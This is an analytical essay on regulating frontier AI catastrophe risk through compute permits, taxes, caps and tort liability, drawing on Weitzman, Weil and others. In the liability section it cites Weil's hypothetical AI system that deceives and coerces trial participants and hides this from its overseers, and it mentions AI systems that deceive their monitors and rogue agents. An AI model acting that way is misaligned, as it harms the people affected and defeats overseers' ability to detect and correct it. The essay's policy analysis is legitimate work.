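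These permits would solve some problems. Auditors can check training compute, as explained earlier, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that a developer can state it before training begins, so a regulator could check most of what a company had sold. The most reliable methods are meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither yet exists in a form good enough for regulators.

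If permits covered training compute instead of catastrophe probability, the government would no longer be capping risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk and argues against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. Better training methods get more capability from the same amount of compute, so the danger could grow every year under a constant cap. The permits would also cover only training, not what a developer did with the finished model.

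The multiplier is meant to make permit requirements reflect risk, but it depends on the same uncertain judgments as Mehta's Effective Compute-at-Risk. It could also increase risk. Suppose danger rises with the square of computing power, and a developer earns a multiplier of 0.5 with safeguards that halve its risk. With the same permits, it can now train a model with twice the computing power. Compared with the original model without safeguards, the larger model is four times as dangerous before safeguards and twice as dangerous after them.

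Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm and that companies might split up training runs to stay below the threshold, but argues that imperfect pricing still works better than none. This argument is plausible if the aim is to slow the largest training runs, but less convincing if the government wants to promise the public a maximum probability of catastrophe.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* also proposes permits related to computing power, but to cut energy use and help smaller companies compete. It caps only the computing power that companies use to serve customers, and exempts training because limiting it would hold back research. In its model, a company balances better performance against the cost of computing. If a permit costs as much as the calculation it covers, and errors are inversely proportional to computing power, the company uses 29% less computing power than it would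 without permits. A developer could meet this cap with a more efficient model that was just as dangerous.

*Risk Contracts* counts risk directly. It suggests an initial personal budget of a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of destroying the world, and a later comment by its author suggests 10⁻¹⁵ for each person alive in 2016. With about 7.5 billion people, the first figure would allow a total risk of almost 4%, and the second would allow 0.00075% (7.5 risk units). The numbers were only illustrations, but the 5,000-fold difference between them shows how little there is to guide the choice of a cap.

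The post requires a seller, before transferring any of its risk budget, to subtract the probability that the buyer will break the rules, as if any breach would destroy the world. A 1% chance of a breach would remove 10,000 risk units from the seller's budget, so under a cap of 100 almost nobody could trade. A milder version would be useful, with sellers surrendering a few extra permits when they sell to a company with a poor safety record.

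### A market with few traders

The sulphur market covered about 3,200 generating units, but a market for frontier AI would have far fewer participants. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Small permit markets sometimes have almost no trading. Montero's *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (2009) reports only one recorded trade on the Fox River in Wisconsin, where the gains from trading water-pollution permits looked large.

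A dominant company can also move the permit price, an effect Hahn analysed in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1982). Suppose that without controls one large developer would impose 60 units of risk and several small ones would together impose another 60, but the cap is 60. For the large developer, and for the small ones as a group, the first unit costs almost nothing to remove and each further unit costs $1 million more than the last. In a competitive market, each side removes 30 units, each permit costs $30 million, and safeguards cost about $900 million in total.

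Now suppose the large developer receives all 60 permits. It makes the most money by selling only 20 of them, because selling more would lower the price of every permit it sold. The price rises to $40 million. The small developers remove 40 units and the large one removes only 20, which raises the total cost of safeguards to about $1 billion, 11% more than necessary. The cap still holds, so the public is just as safe. In Hahn's model, this waste disappears only if the large developer starts with exactly the number of permits it would use in a competitive market (30 in this example), and a regulator rarely knows that number.

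In the sulphur market, four companies received 43% of the allowances for 1995 to 1999, but Montero reports that two studies found no sign that they had manipulated the market. This is reassuring, though those four had many other companies to trade with.

An AI developer might also buy permits to shut out its rivals. At $20 million each, all 100 would cost $2 billion, or 4% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion. A monopoly on frontier AI could be worth much more than the permits, even if their price rose fivefold. Other economists have argued that large companies will hoard permits to raise rivals' costs. Montero is less sure, because a dominant company that restricts its own output needs fewer permits. In Montero's numerical example, the two effects cancel out. A developer that could exclude every competitor would have a much stronger motive to hoard permits than the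 companies in that example.

Limits on holdings and short expiry dates would make hoarding harder. The regulator could also reserve permits for newcomers, as EPA did by holding back about 2.8% of sulphur allowances for auction. The same share of only 100 permits would be fewer than three, so the reserve would have to be larger. Hoarding does have one benefit, since an unused permit adds no risk. Anyone, including environmental groups, may bid for sulphur allowances (EPA, 2025), and a charity could likewise buy catastrophe permits and leave them unused.

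A better auction could reduce the problems caused by having few bidders. When everyone pays the same price, a large bidder gains by understating how many permits it wants. Montero proposes rebates that leave each company paying only what its permits would have been worth to the other bidders, so understating its demand gains it nothing. In a simulation with five polluters on the Bío Bío River in Chile, cutting pollution cost $3.8 million a year under this auction, compared with $11.7 million under a uniform standard.

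### Permits for the most optimistic bidder

Even an honest auction sells permits to whoever will pay the most. A comment on *Secondary Risk Markets*, a forum post about insuring rare disasters, describes a rule that only three AI systems may be trained each year, with companies bidding for the right. The permits would go to the companies that expected to make the most money, rather than those least likely to fail.

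Suppose C and D want the same permit for a training run. Each would earn $10 billion if the run succeeded and lose its entire $500 billion value in a catastrophe. C puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, so the permit is worth about $9.5 billion to it. D puts the chance at 1% and would pay only $4.9 billion. C gets the permit even if D is right, and a company that sees little danger will probably spend less on preventing it. The post connects this to the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of several people can act alone and the one who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to do so.

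Counting permits in units of risk reduces the advantage of optimistic developers, because a run that the regulator rates as ten times more dangerous needs ten times as many permits, whatever its developer believes. The developer's own expected loss from a run rated at ten units is only $5 million, so optimism about safety hardly changes its bid. An optimistic developer could still gain by persuading the regulator to lower the rating.

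*Secondary Risk Markets* suggests using bets to correct insurers' optimism about risk. For example, a photographer needs cover for a borrowed $1,000 camera. One insurer thinks there is a 5% chance that the photographer will break it and asks for $51, while another thinks the chance is 9%. Normally the photographer takes the cheaper offer, and the second insurer cannot profit from its doubts. Under the proposal, the first insurer must also offer bets on whether the camera will break. The second insurer bets that it will, and the price of cover moves towards $70.

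A commenter pointed out that the second insurer would then gain if the camera broke, which would be an alarming incentive if the bets were about an AI catastrophe. The author also concedes that the bets, like the scoring rules described earlier, don't work for extinction. For that risk, the number of permits a developer needs would still depend on the regulator's estimate.

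## When a price is safer than a limit

A regulator that knew exactly what safeguards cost could get the same result with a charge or a cap. Since it doesn't know, it has to choose between a charge, which leaves the amount of risk uncertain, and a cap, which leaves the cost uncertain. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) worked out which uncertainty does less damage.

### Weitzman's formula

Suppose developers remove *q* units of risk, which costs them *C*(*q*) and benefits the public by *B*(*q*). Let *C*″ be how much more each unit costs to remove than the one before. It is positive, because developers use the cheapest safeguards first. Let *B*″ be the change in benefit from one unit to the next, which is negative if the first units removed are the most harmful. Finally, let σ² be the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of removing another unit. The expected advantage of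 a price over a limit is then

Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²).

A price is better when Δ is positive, which happens when costs change faster than benefits from one unit to the next.

Suppose *C*″ is 2 and σ² is 4, in millions of dollars, so the regulator's cost estimate is typically wrong by $2 million. The regulator wants developers to remove ten units because it expects the tenth to cost $20 million and be worth the same. Each unit then turns out to cost $2 million more than expected. Developers still remove ten units under a limit, but only nine under a charge of $20 million per unit. The best number is between nine and ten, depending on how quickly the benefit of each additional unit falls.

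| | *B*″ = −0.5 | *B*″ = −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of units to remove | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| Loss under the limit (10 units) | $0.8m | $0.2m |
| Loss under the charge (9 units) | $0.05m | $3.2m |
| Advantage of the charge | +$0.75m | −$3m |

In the first case, the limit makes developers remove 0.8 units too many. The waste per unit rises from zero to $2 million, averaging $1 million, so the total is $0.8 million. The losses would be the same if costs were $2 million lower than expected, which is why the bottom row matches the formula: 4 × (−0.5 + 2)/8 = 0.75 and 4 × (−8 + 2)/8 = −3.

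A larger variance increases the advantage of whichever instrument is better. A charge misses the planned amount by more when the cost of removing each additional unit rises slowly. If each unit cost only $0.25 million more to remove than the last, the same $2 million error would make developers remove eight units fewer than planned instead of one, and the charge's advantage in the first case would change from +$0.75 million to −$8 million. When costs rise very steeply, the charge and the limit lead to almost the same amount, so the choice between them hardly matters.

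The formula does not include uncertainty about the harm. If removing each unit turns out to be worth $6 million more than expected, developers still remove ten units under either a price or a limit, because they respond only to their own costs and the rule. The public therefore loses the same amount either way. So the forecasters' eightfold disagreement about extinction is not, by itself, a reason to prefer a limit.

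The formula is an approximation for small cost errors. Weitzman also thought that prices could be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities, because Δ becomes hugely negative if benefits are very steep or costs very flat, but hugely positive only for rare combinations of benefits and costs. He gave the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would divide the work efficiently, but the rescue would fail if too few responded.

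A price does better against fixed quotas when there are many companies. With five developers whose costs vary independently, the second case changes from −$3 million to +$0.2 million, because a price shifts work to developers with low costs and separate fixed quotas do not. Tradable permits also shift the work, so a price doesn't have this advantage over a permit market.

### If the unit is probability

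When the regulator measures risk in units of probability and the size of the loss is fixed, every unit does the same expected harm. In the example, removing the tenth unit is worth $20 million, the same as removing the first. *B*″ is therefore zero, so the formula reduces to σ²/(2*C*″) and a price always does better than a limit, here by $1 million.

The benefit curve slopes very slightly, in the direction that favours the charge. If other sources already create a 2% chance of the same catastrophe, one more unit of risk adds 2% less expected harm, because the catastrophe might happen anyway. Removing one unit of risk therefore makes removing the next slightly more valuable.

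This is a strong argument for a charge if the regulator can count the units. As discussed earlier, it mostly can't, so it would probably regulate computing power or tested capabilities instead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that computing power and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well.

### If the unit is computing power

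The benefit curve now depends on how danger grows with computing power. Suppose models trained with at least 10²⁷ calculations can guide someone through making a dangerous virus, which adds 1,000 risk units, or $20 billion of expected harm. The regulator sets a tax that it expects will keep the largest training run to 8 × 10²⁶ calculations. If a larger model is slightly more profitable than expected, a developer may train with 1.1 × 10²⁷ calculations, pay a little more tax and add the $20 billion of expected harm. A limit would have prevented this, though the developer's model would have been somewhat less capable.

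A blog post by felipecalerof, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, applies this reasoning to several kinds of harm. It favours caps where harm would jump sharply, as with misalignment and catastrophic misuse, and taxes where harm would rise smoothly, as with unemployment. But it also argues that a cap that is too tight could devastate the industry, whereas a tax makes the economic cost more predictable.

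But a jump favours a limit only if the regulator knows roughly where it is. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ calculations, and each doubling is equally likely to reach it. That range contains about 6.6 doublings, so each has a 15% chance of crossing the threshold and adds $3 billion of expected harm. Because every doubling adds the same amount, the curve measured in doublings is flat again and a charge does better. If tests then showed that the threshold lay within the next doubling, that doubling would add the whole $20 billion, and a limit would be safer.

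A regulator that knew the threshold could instead set a tax that jumps by $20 billion at that point. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell raised this objection to Weitzman's comparison in general form, arguing that a charge that varies with the amount can do better than a fixed limit. Kang's *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026), which reuses Weitzman's title, allows the regulator any such schedule but assumes that the regulator knows only the average harm per unit, not which users cause most of the harm. The regulator then picks the policy with the best worst-case result.

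If heavier users might do more harm per unit, the best policy is a ceiling on each user, with no tax below it. In the worst case, the heaviest users do all the harm, so restricting anyone else achieves nothing. A uniform tax is best if the regulator knows that heavier users tend to do less harm per unit. Frontier developers use the most computing power, and each of their calculations probably creates more danger than a small company's, which favors a ceiling. But the regulator still has to know the average harm, and planning only for the worst case ignores how unlikely that case may be.

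### When costs and dangers rise together

Weitzman assumed that errors in the regulator's estimates of cost and harm are uncorrelated. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, dropped that assumption, which means subtracting the covariance of the two errors, divided by *C*″, from the advantage of a price. Suppose the regulator's estimate of the harm per unit is typically wrong by $6 million, and this error has a correlation of 0.25 with the cost error. The covariance is then 0.25 × 2 × 6 = 3, so the advantage of a price in the first case falls from +$0.75 million to 0.75 − 3/2, or −$0.75 million.

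A charge makes developers remove less risk when removal is expensive, which is a problem if removal is most expensive when the risk is worst. This could easily happen with AI, because a model that turns out to be more capable than expected is more expensive to hold back and probably more dangerous. But if an unexpected advance mostly helped defenders, for example by speeding up vaccine design, delaying it would cost more even though the remaining danger was smaller. For the most general models, it seems more likely that cost and danger would rise together.

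*Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (Karp and Traeger, 2018) found that the cost of cutting carbon emissions and the damage from emitting are positively correlated. An invention that makes cuts cheaper now also makes them cheaper later, so less carbon will accumulate and a tonne emitted today will do less damage. A quota can therefore beat a tax even if the damage curve is nearly flat. The effect is stronger when companies adopt the invention slowly.

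Like carbon, published model weights accumulate and nobody can recall them. For extinction, however, a lasting safety breakthrough would also have an opposite effect, because it would make later catastrophes less likely and so make surviving this year worth more. This effect favours a charge over a limit.

### A firm tolerance

Society may refuse to accept more than a certain level of risk, whatever the price. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines one such limit, proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The proposal would limit the existential risk from each frontier company to, for example, 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. That is 10,000 risk units a month, 1,000 times what Developer A imposes in a year. Over 30 months, even a company that always obeyed the limit could create a 26% chance of catastrophe.

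With a firm tolerance of 1%, going from 0.9% to 1.1% counts as much worse than going from 0.7% to 0.9%. This puts a kink in the benefit curve, so Weitzman's comparison favours a limit. Expected harm alone doesn't justify the kink, because both increases add the same expected harm. A better reason is that people are entitled not to face more than a certain danger without their consent.

If a regulator sets a ceiling on risk, the length of the delay needed to stay below it is uncertain. In Gan's scenario, a country can slow its developers by 12 months before a rival catches up. Staying below the ceiling takes a 25-month delay if safety research is half as productive as the central estimate, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The regulator might then have to give up either the ceiling or the country's lead.

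Limiting capability research to 7.7% of a company's computing power, down from 50%, extends development from 18 to 30 months however productive safety research is, but the risk of catastrophe still depends on that productivity. If safety research achieves nothing, the limit raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models remain in use for longer.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

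If the regulator sets a charge too low, it can raise it the next year, but it can't undo the release of model weights that a developer published in the meantime. A limit that is too tight is easier to correct, although the delay it causes may also do permanent harm, such as the deaths of patients whom a new drug would have saved.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting, but cannot reverse an expansion. The company also cares less about harm than society does, or gains more from success. In this model, an adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result of any scheme of taxes, subsidies and caps, whatever the company knows and however much it favours expansion. The speed limit is a hard cap on how far the company may expand in each period, and the regulator changes it as it learns more.

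The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself. The company is more eager to expand than society is, so it stays below the cap only when it thinks waiting for more information is worth the lost profit. Society then gains at least as much from waiting, because it has more to lose if the technology is harmful. The regulator therefore does no worse than if it had made every decision itself.

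The guarantee holds only if the regulator can enforce the cap and choose it sensibly from what it knows. It also concerns the worst case, so a well-chosen tax might do better on average. Still, the result is the strongest theoretical argument for limiting the release of model weights, where the assumption that nobody can reverse an expansion is literally true.

### Charges and limits together

If a regulator is confident about the harm from ordinary risk but much less confident about the harm beyond a certain level of capability, it could use a price for ordinary risk and a limit for capabilities beyond that level. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed an early mixed scheme for pollution. Companies hold permits, pay a fee for each unit of pollution their permits don't cover, and receive a smaller payment for each permit they don't use.

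An AI regulator might issue permits for 100 units of risk, charge developers $40 million for each unit beyond their permits, and pay them $10 million for each permit they leave unused. If removing a unit costs more than $40 million, developers pay the fee and total risk exceeds 100 units. If it costs less than $10 million, they reduce risk below 100 units and collect the payment. The permit price stays between $10 million and $40 million.

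A common design for carbon is a permit market with a price ceiling, or safety valve, at which the government sells as many extra permits as companies want. The ceiling suits carbon because one year's emissions barely change the amount already in the air, so each extra ton emitted that year does about the same damage. Under those conditions, *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer, 1997) found that the best tax would produce roughly five times the expected gain of the best fixed limit.

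Suppose the AI permits usually cost $20 million and the government offers extra ones at $60 million. A developer that expects to make $100 billion by reaching a new capability first could buy 1,000 extra permits for $60 billion, and the total risk would rise from 100 units to 1,100. If a unit does $20 million of harm, and the $100 billion is not just profit taken from rivals, the sale is worthwhile. But if the danger is extinction, which was valued earlier at $3.4 billion a unit, the extra permits would add $3.4 trillion of expected harm and the government would receive $60 billion for them.

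A carbon regulator can also make up for extra permits by issuing fewer the next year, but issuing fewer AI permits after a catastrophe would not undo it. Carbon permits often become expensive for reasons that do not make a tonne of carbon more harmful, such as a cold winter or costly natural gas. But AI permits may become expensive because developers are close to something both very valuable and very dangerous, in which case the government would sell the most extra permits when it should sell the fewest. A government that uses a price ceiling at all should set it at the highest plausible estimate of the harm and limit how many extra permits it will sell.

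A price floor avoids this danger. If the government refused to sell permits for less than $10 million, developers would keep removing the risks that cost least to remove, even if the cap proved far too loose, as Europe's first carbon cap did.

*Smart Cap* (Karp and Traeger, 2025) proposes a cap that adjusts automatically to the permit price, which signals companies' costs. For pollution, the regulator would usually issue more permits when the price rises. For AI, the right response depends on the correlation between costs and danger. In the first case above, where harm estimates are typically wrong by $6 million, a fixed cap would be the best policy if the correlation were one-third, because danger would rise on average by as much as costs. If the correlation were higher, the regulator should issue fewer permits when the price rises.

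### A hard cap with a rising tax below it

The proposal by felipecalerof combines a cap and a tax on the computing power that companies use for research and development. Each company would face a hard annual cap. Below the cap, it would face a progressive tax that exempts small companies and whose rate rises as a company approaches the cap. A separate cap on individual training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one huge model. By the post's estimate, final training runs use only about a tenth of research computing power, so a cap on them alone would not restrict most research into better methods.

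The regulator could raise the caps over time and allow more computing power to any company that showed it could manage faster progress safely. That condition would give developers a reason to make their research safer, which a tax on computing power alone would not.

Progressive rates can also be wasteful. A large developer pays a higher rate than a small one, so it may give up valuable research while the smaller one continues with less valuable work. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (2010) weighs this waste against the benefit of a rising price. The best schedule is steeper when the regulator knows less about costs overall, and flatter when it knows that companies differ widely. The case for a steep schedule is stronger if large developers create more danger with each calculation, as Kang's analysis allows for.

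The proposal's main difficulty is that chips and training methods keep improving while the cap is in force, so reaching the forbidden level becomes cheaper every year. More companies and countries can then reach it, and the gain from breaking the rules grows. Lifting the cap suddenly could also cause a burst of progress. The tax relieves some of this pressure because companies become willing to pay more as computing power becomes more useful, but for the same reason a fixed tax slows them less each year.

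Companies might also evade the cap by recording computing power used for research as power used to serve customers. A regulator could check by subtracting customers' use from a company's total, though a dishonest company might falsify that figure too. The cap on single training runs is harder to evade because one enormous run is difficult to disguise.

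## Liability as a price paid after the harm

Under liability, the price of a risk is the developer's expected payment, which is the probability of the harm times the chance that victims win in court times the damages. For the $20 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example, this equals the charge of $20 million per risk unit only if victims are certain to win and collect in full. If they had a one-in-four chance of winning, the price would be $5 million per unit, and Developer A, which must spend $10 million to remove a unit, would stop removing any.

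### What each rule makes a developer count

Under negligence, a developer pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an AI developer in the United States is generally liable only if it failed to take a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have prevented the harm.

Suppose a model carries ten units of risk, each with $20 million of expected harm to others. Customary safeguards remove four units. A technique that nobody else uses yet would remove four more for $50 million, preventing $80 million of expected harm. Under negligence, a developer with the customary safeguards owes nothing for the six units that remain, so it gains nothing by paying for the technique. Under strict liability, it owes damages for any harm the model causes, so the technique saves it $80 million in expected damages.

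Negligence also doesn't cover the decision to build the model at all. If no one can get below six units, a model that earns $90 million causes $120 million in expected harm, and its careful developer still owes nothing. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises this doubt about AI agents, because reasonable care may not eliminate the risk they pose to third parties.

Exclusive liability makes one party solely liable for harm, as nuclear law in many countries does with reactor operators. Victims know whom to sue, and only one company needs insurance. If the developer is the liable party, it has a financial reason to prevent even the harm that careless customers cause, but those customers lose their own financial reason to be careful. If a customer could remove a unit of risk with $1 million of monitoring, and the developer would have to spend $15 million, the developer could offer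 a discount to customers who install the monitoring, which is feasible with a few large companies but not with millions of individual users.

### Why Weil prefers lawsuits to a risk tax

Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that a tax suits carbon but lawsuits suit AI. (Tort law lets people sue for harm other than a broken contract.) A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. Two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, but when AI causes harm, the harm will usually have come from a specific system.

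A tax office would have to assign a number of risk units to every training run and release, most of which will never hurt anyone. If one release in a thousand does harm, the tax office has to make a thousand estimates, while a court has to value one loss. Liability also leaves the developer, which knows more than officials do, to work out which safeguards are effective. Weil, interviewed by Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, called the result a "misalignment tax" because a developer pays for unsafe systems rather than for AI in general.

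This argument is good when the developer can afford to pay for the harm. The court's advantage is much smaller for catastrophes, because it cannot simply wait for the loss and then order the developer to pay for it.

### When the bill is larger than the company

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. It can lose no more than it owns, so

expected harm = $10 trillion × 1/1,000 = $10 billion

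expected liability = $100 billion × 1/1,000 = $0.1 billion.

The firm counts 1% of the harm, so it would turn down a $200 million safeguard that removed the whole risk, even though the safeguard would be worth $10 billion to other people. It also has no financial reason to limit damage beyond the value of its assets. An emergency plan that cut the loss from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would spare the public $9 billion of expected harm but save the firm nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it.

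Much smaller disasters would also exhaust this firm. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Ordinary insurance would not close the gap. Weil told Filan that policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion, which is enough for a thousand deaths at $10 million a life.

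### Damages for a near miss

Weil proposes charging for a catastrophe before it happens. When a system has done smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, beyond the victim's own loss, to cover the risk of a disaster that nobody could compensate.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 participants, so each receives $20 million in addition to the $100,000.

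That $2 billion award is large enough only if a deployment like this always ends in a lawsuit. If the system had a 10% chance of failing in a visible and survivable way, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million for $2 billion of risk. To make the expected payment match the risk, the court has to divide the expected uncompensable harm by the probability of such a failure, which here gives an award of $20 billion.

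The division can produce enormous sums. One unit of extinction risk came to $3.4 billion earlier, counting only American lives. If there is a 1% chance that the danger first appears in a survivable case, the award must be

$3.4 billion / 0.01 = $340 billion,

which is more than three times what the $100 billion firm is worth. The table shows how the firm's expected payment depends on the chance of a survivable case, leaving aside compensation for the victims' own losses.

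| Chance of a survivable case | Award needed | What the firm can pay | Firm's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $6.8bn | $6.8bn | $3.4bn |
| 10% | $34bn | $34bn | $3.4bn |
| 3.4% | $100bn | $100bn | $3.4bn |
| 1% | $340bn | $100bn | $1bn |
| 0.1% | $3.4tn | $100bn | $0.1bn |

Even at 1%, the remedy makes the firm count $1 billion, almost a third of the right amount. That is 10,000 times the $0.1 million it would count without the remedy, when it would consider only a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 billion.

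But once the award exceeds the firm's assets, liability distorts the firm's incentives. Halving the risk of extinction would cut the award from $340 billion to $170 billion, but the firm would still lose everything. Halving the chance of a survivable case would halve its expected payment. The firm therefore gains by suppressing warnings rather than by preventing the catastrophe. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability could have this effect, and wants damages to depend heavily on how far preventing the smaller harm would also prevent the larger one. Harm from an AI system that deceives its monitors would then lead to high punitive damages, while harm from one that misreads a prescription might lead to none.

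A jury would have to estimate that connection as well as the two probabilities, so liability loses much of its advantage over a tax. Weil replies that every policy for reducing risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury has more evidence than a regulator because it decides after the system has failed. Individual awards also don't have to be accurate. If they are right on average, a developer that cares about its average costs will take the right precautions. But jurors who have just heard how a system went wrong may overestimate the danger, so Weil warns them to ask what the developer should have believed when it deployed the system.

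A fixed formula would give the jury less discretion over damages. The economist Robin Hanson suggested one that raises the damages for each item the case meets on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil thinks giving each item equal weight is arbitrary, and points out that many are matters of degree. A legislature could still write a better formula into law, which would make awards more predictable.

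None of this helps if the first serious failure is the catastrophe. Weil accepts that limit but sees no strong reason to expect the first failure to be catastrophic. The incidents of July 2026 support Weil's view for autonomous AI agents, since those agents did limited harm in ways that suggested worse could follow. They are weaker evidence about engineered pandemics, where a first successful attack could be very large.

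### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes that when a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. American states already run similar funds, through which insurers cover the claims of an insurer that has failed. A formula would set each developer's share according to how risky it was, and might use its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

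Suppose five developers are each worth $100 billion, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance a year of causing $300 billion of harm. The responsible developer pays $100 billion and, assuming equal shares for simplicity, the other four pay $50 billion each, so the victims are fully compensated. Each developer now expects to lose $0.1 billion a year from its own catastrophes and $0.2 billion from its rivals'. Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring one another, sharing safety tools and agreeing on minimum practices, with an antitrust exemption if necessary.

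For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the same five developers could together pay only $500 billion, which raises the share of the harm covered from 1% to 5%. The scheme is better suited to disasters that would bankrupt one company than to those that would bankrupt the whole industry.

Sharing liability could speed up the race between developers, which Friedman also hopes it will slow. Without sharing, a developer that causes the $300 billion catastrophe loses $100 billion, and one that holds back owes nothing. With sharing, a developer that holds back still owes $50 billion if a rival causes the catastrophe, so the effective legal penalty for going first falls by half. As in Tan's model of a race, a loss that a company bears no matter who deploys does not discourage it from deploying. The scheme therefore slows the race only if developers reach and enforce safety agreements.

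The formula for the shares is also weak because it uses computing power, model size and revenue. A developer could reduce its share by shrinking, but not by installing better safeguards.

Moral hazard, taking less care because someone else bears the loss, is less of a problem. If the responsible developer has to spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything, it has as much to lose as it does now. Friedman adds that developers already leave losses they cannot cover to the public, which cannot watch them as closely as their competitors can. An exception might be worthwhile for a company close to a major safety breakthrough, with rivals paying earlier, perhaps as a loan.

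### Proof, delay and other people's choices

Even under strict liability, which removes the need to prove carelessness, victims of an engineered pandemic would have to show which model the attacker had used and that the attack would have failed without it. If three equally helpful models were on sale, each developer could argue that the attacker would have used another. Courts have sometimes allowed claims despite such problems. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let people whose mothers had taken the drug DES recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market share, because they could not tell which company had made the pills. Causation should be easier to prove when the harm comes from an AI agent whose developer keeps a record of what it did.

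Weil gives an example in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next system causes a disaster. No court could hold Meta liable for the disaster, and Weil concedes that open models may need direct regulation.

Harm from a model often involves companies and users other than its developer. One company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell it. Weil explained to Filan that in most American states, victims can collect the whole judgment from any one of the liable companies, which can then recover the others' shares. That protects victims when some of the companies can't pay. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the person who causes the harm may be a stranger using a copy with the safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the model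 bill mentioned at the start, would make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from such copies for five years after release. The time limit is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because the copies remain usable after five years.

Courts are slow, so a developer may replace a model several times before a case about it ends. Weil answers that developers respond to the liability they expect, so a legislature can change their behaviour at once by settling the rules in advance. Legislation can make the rules clear in this way, but the size of the awards will stay uncertain until juries have decided some cases.

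The limits on punitive damages are more serious. American courts usually require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove against an AI developer. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, but they would still be bound by the Constitution, under which the Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. In the clinical trial, punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. If the injuries came to $10 million, an award of $340 billion would be 34,000 times as much. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples, but a court would have to go far beyond them.

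Liability also has little effect on managers who ignore a small chance of ruin or don't believe in it. Filan suggested to Weil that the main problem may be poor judgment rather than poor incentives. Weil would require insurance, so that a more cautious company also has to accept the risk. He admits that no policy short of a ban can help if everyone mistakes a dangerous system for a safe one.

### The law at the end of 2026

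The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He also refused to give the companies a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The emphasis had changed within the year, as an earlier federal framework held that developers should not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools (The Fulcrum).

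On October 9 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It did not specify the consequences for developers that don't, and Eastland reports that few precedents settle who pays for damage by a rogue agent. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent that acts by itself. According to Stanciuc, Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and leave nobody legally responsible. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation, because someone still has to write the rules that make liability work.

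Members of Congress have proposed several liability rules, which differ in what they would make developers take into account. On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, which is close to strict liability. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

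A bipartisan bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is closer to negligence, because it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The bill covers both criminal and civil liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Weil thinks any federal scheme should expressly preserve the right to sue under state law.

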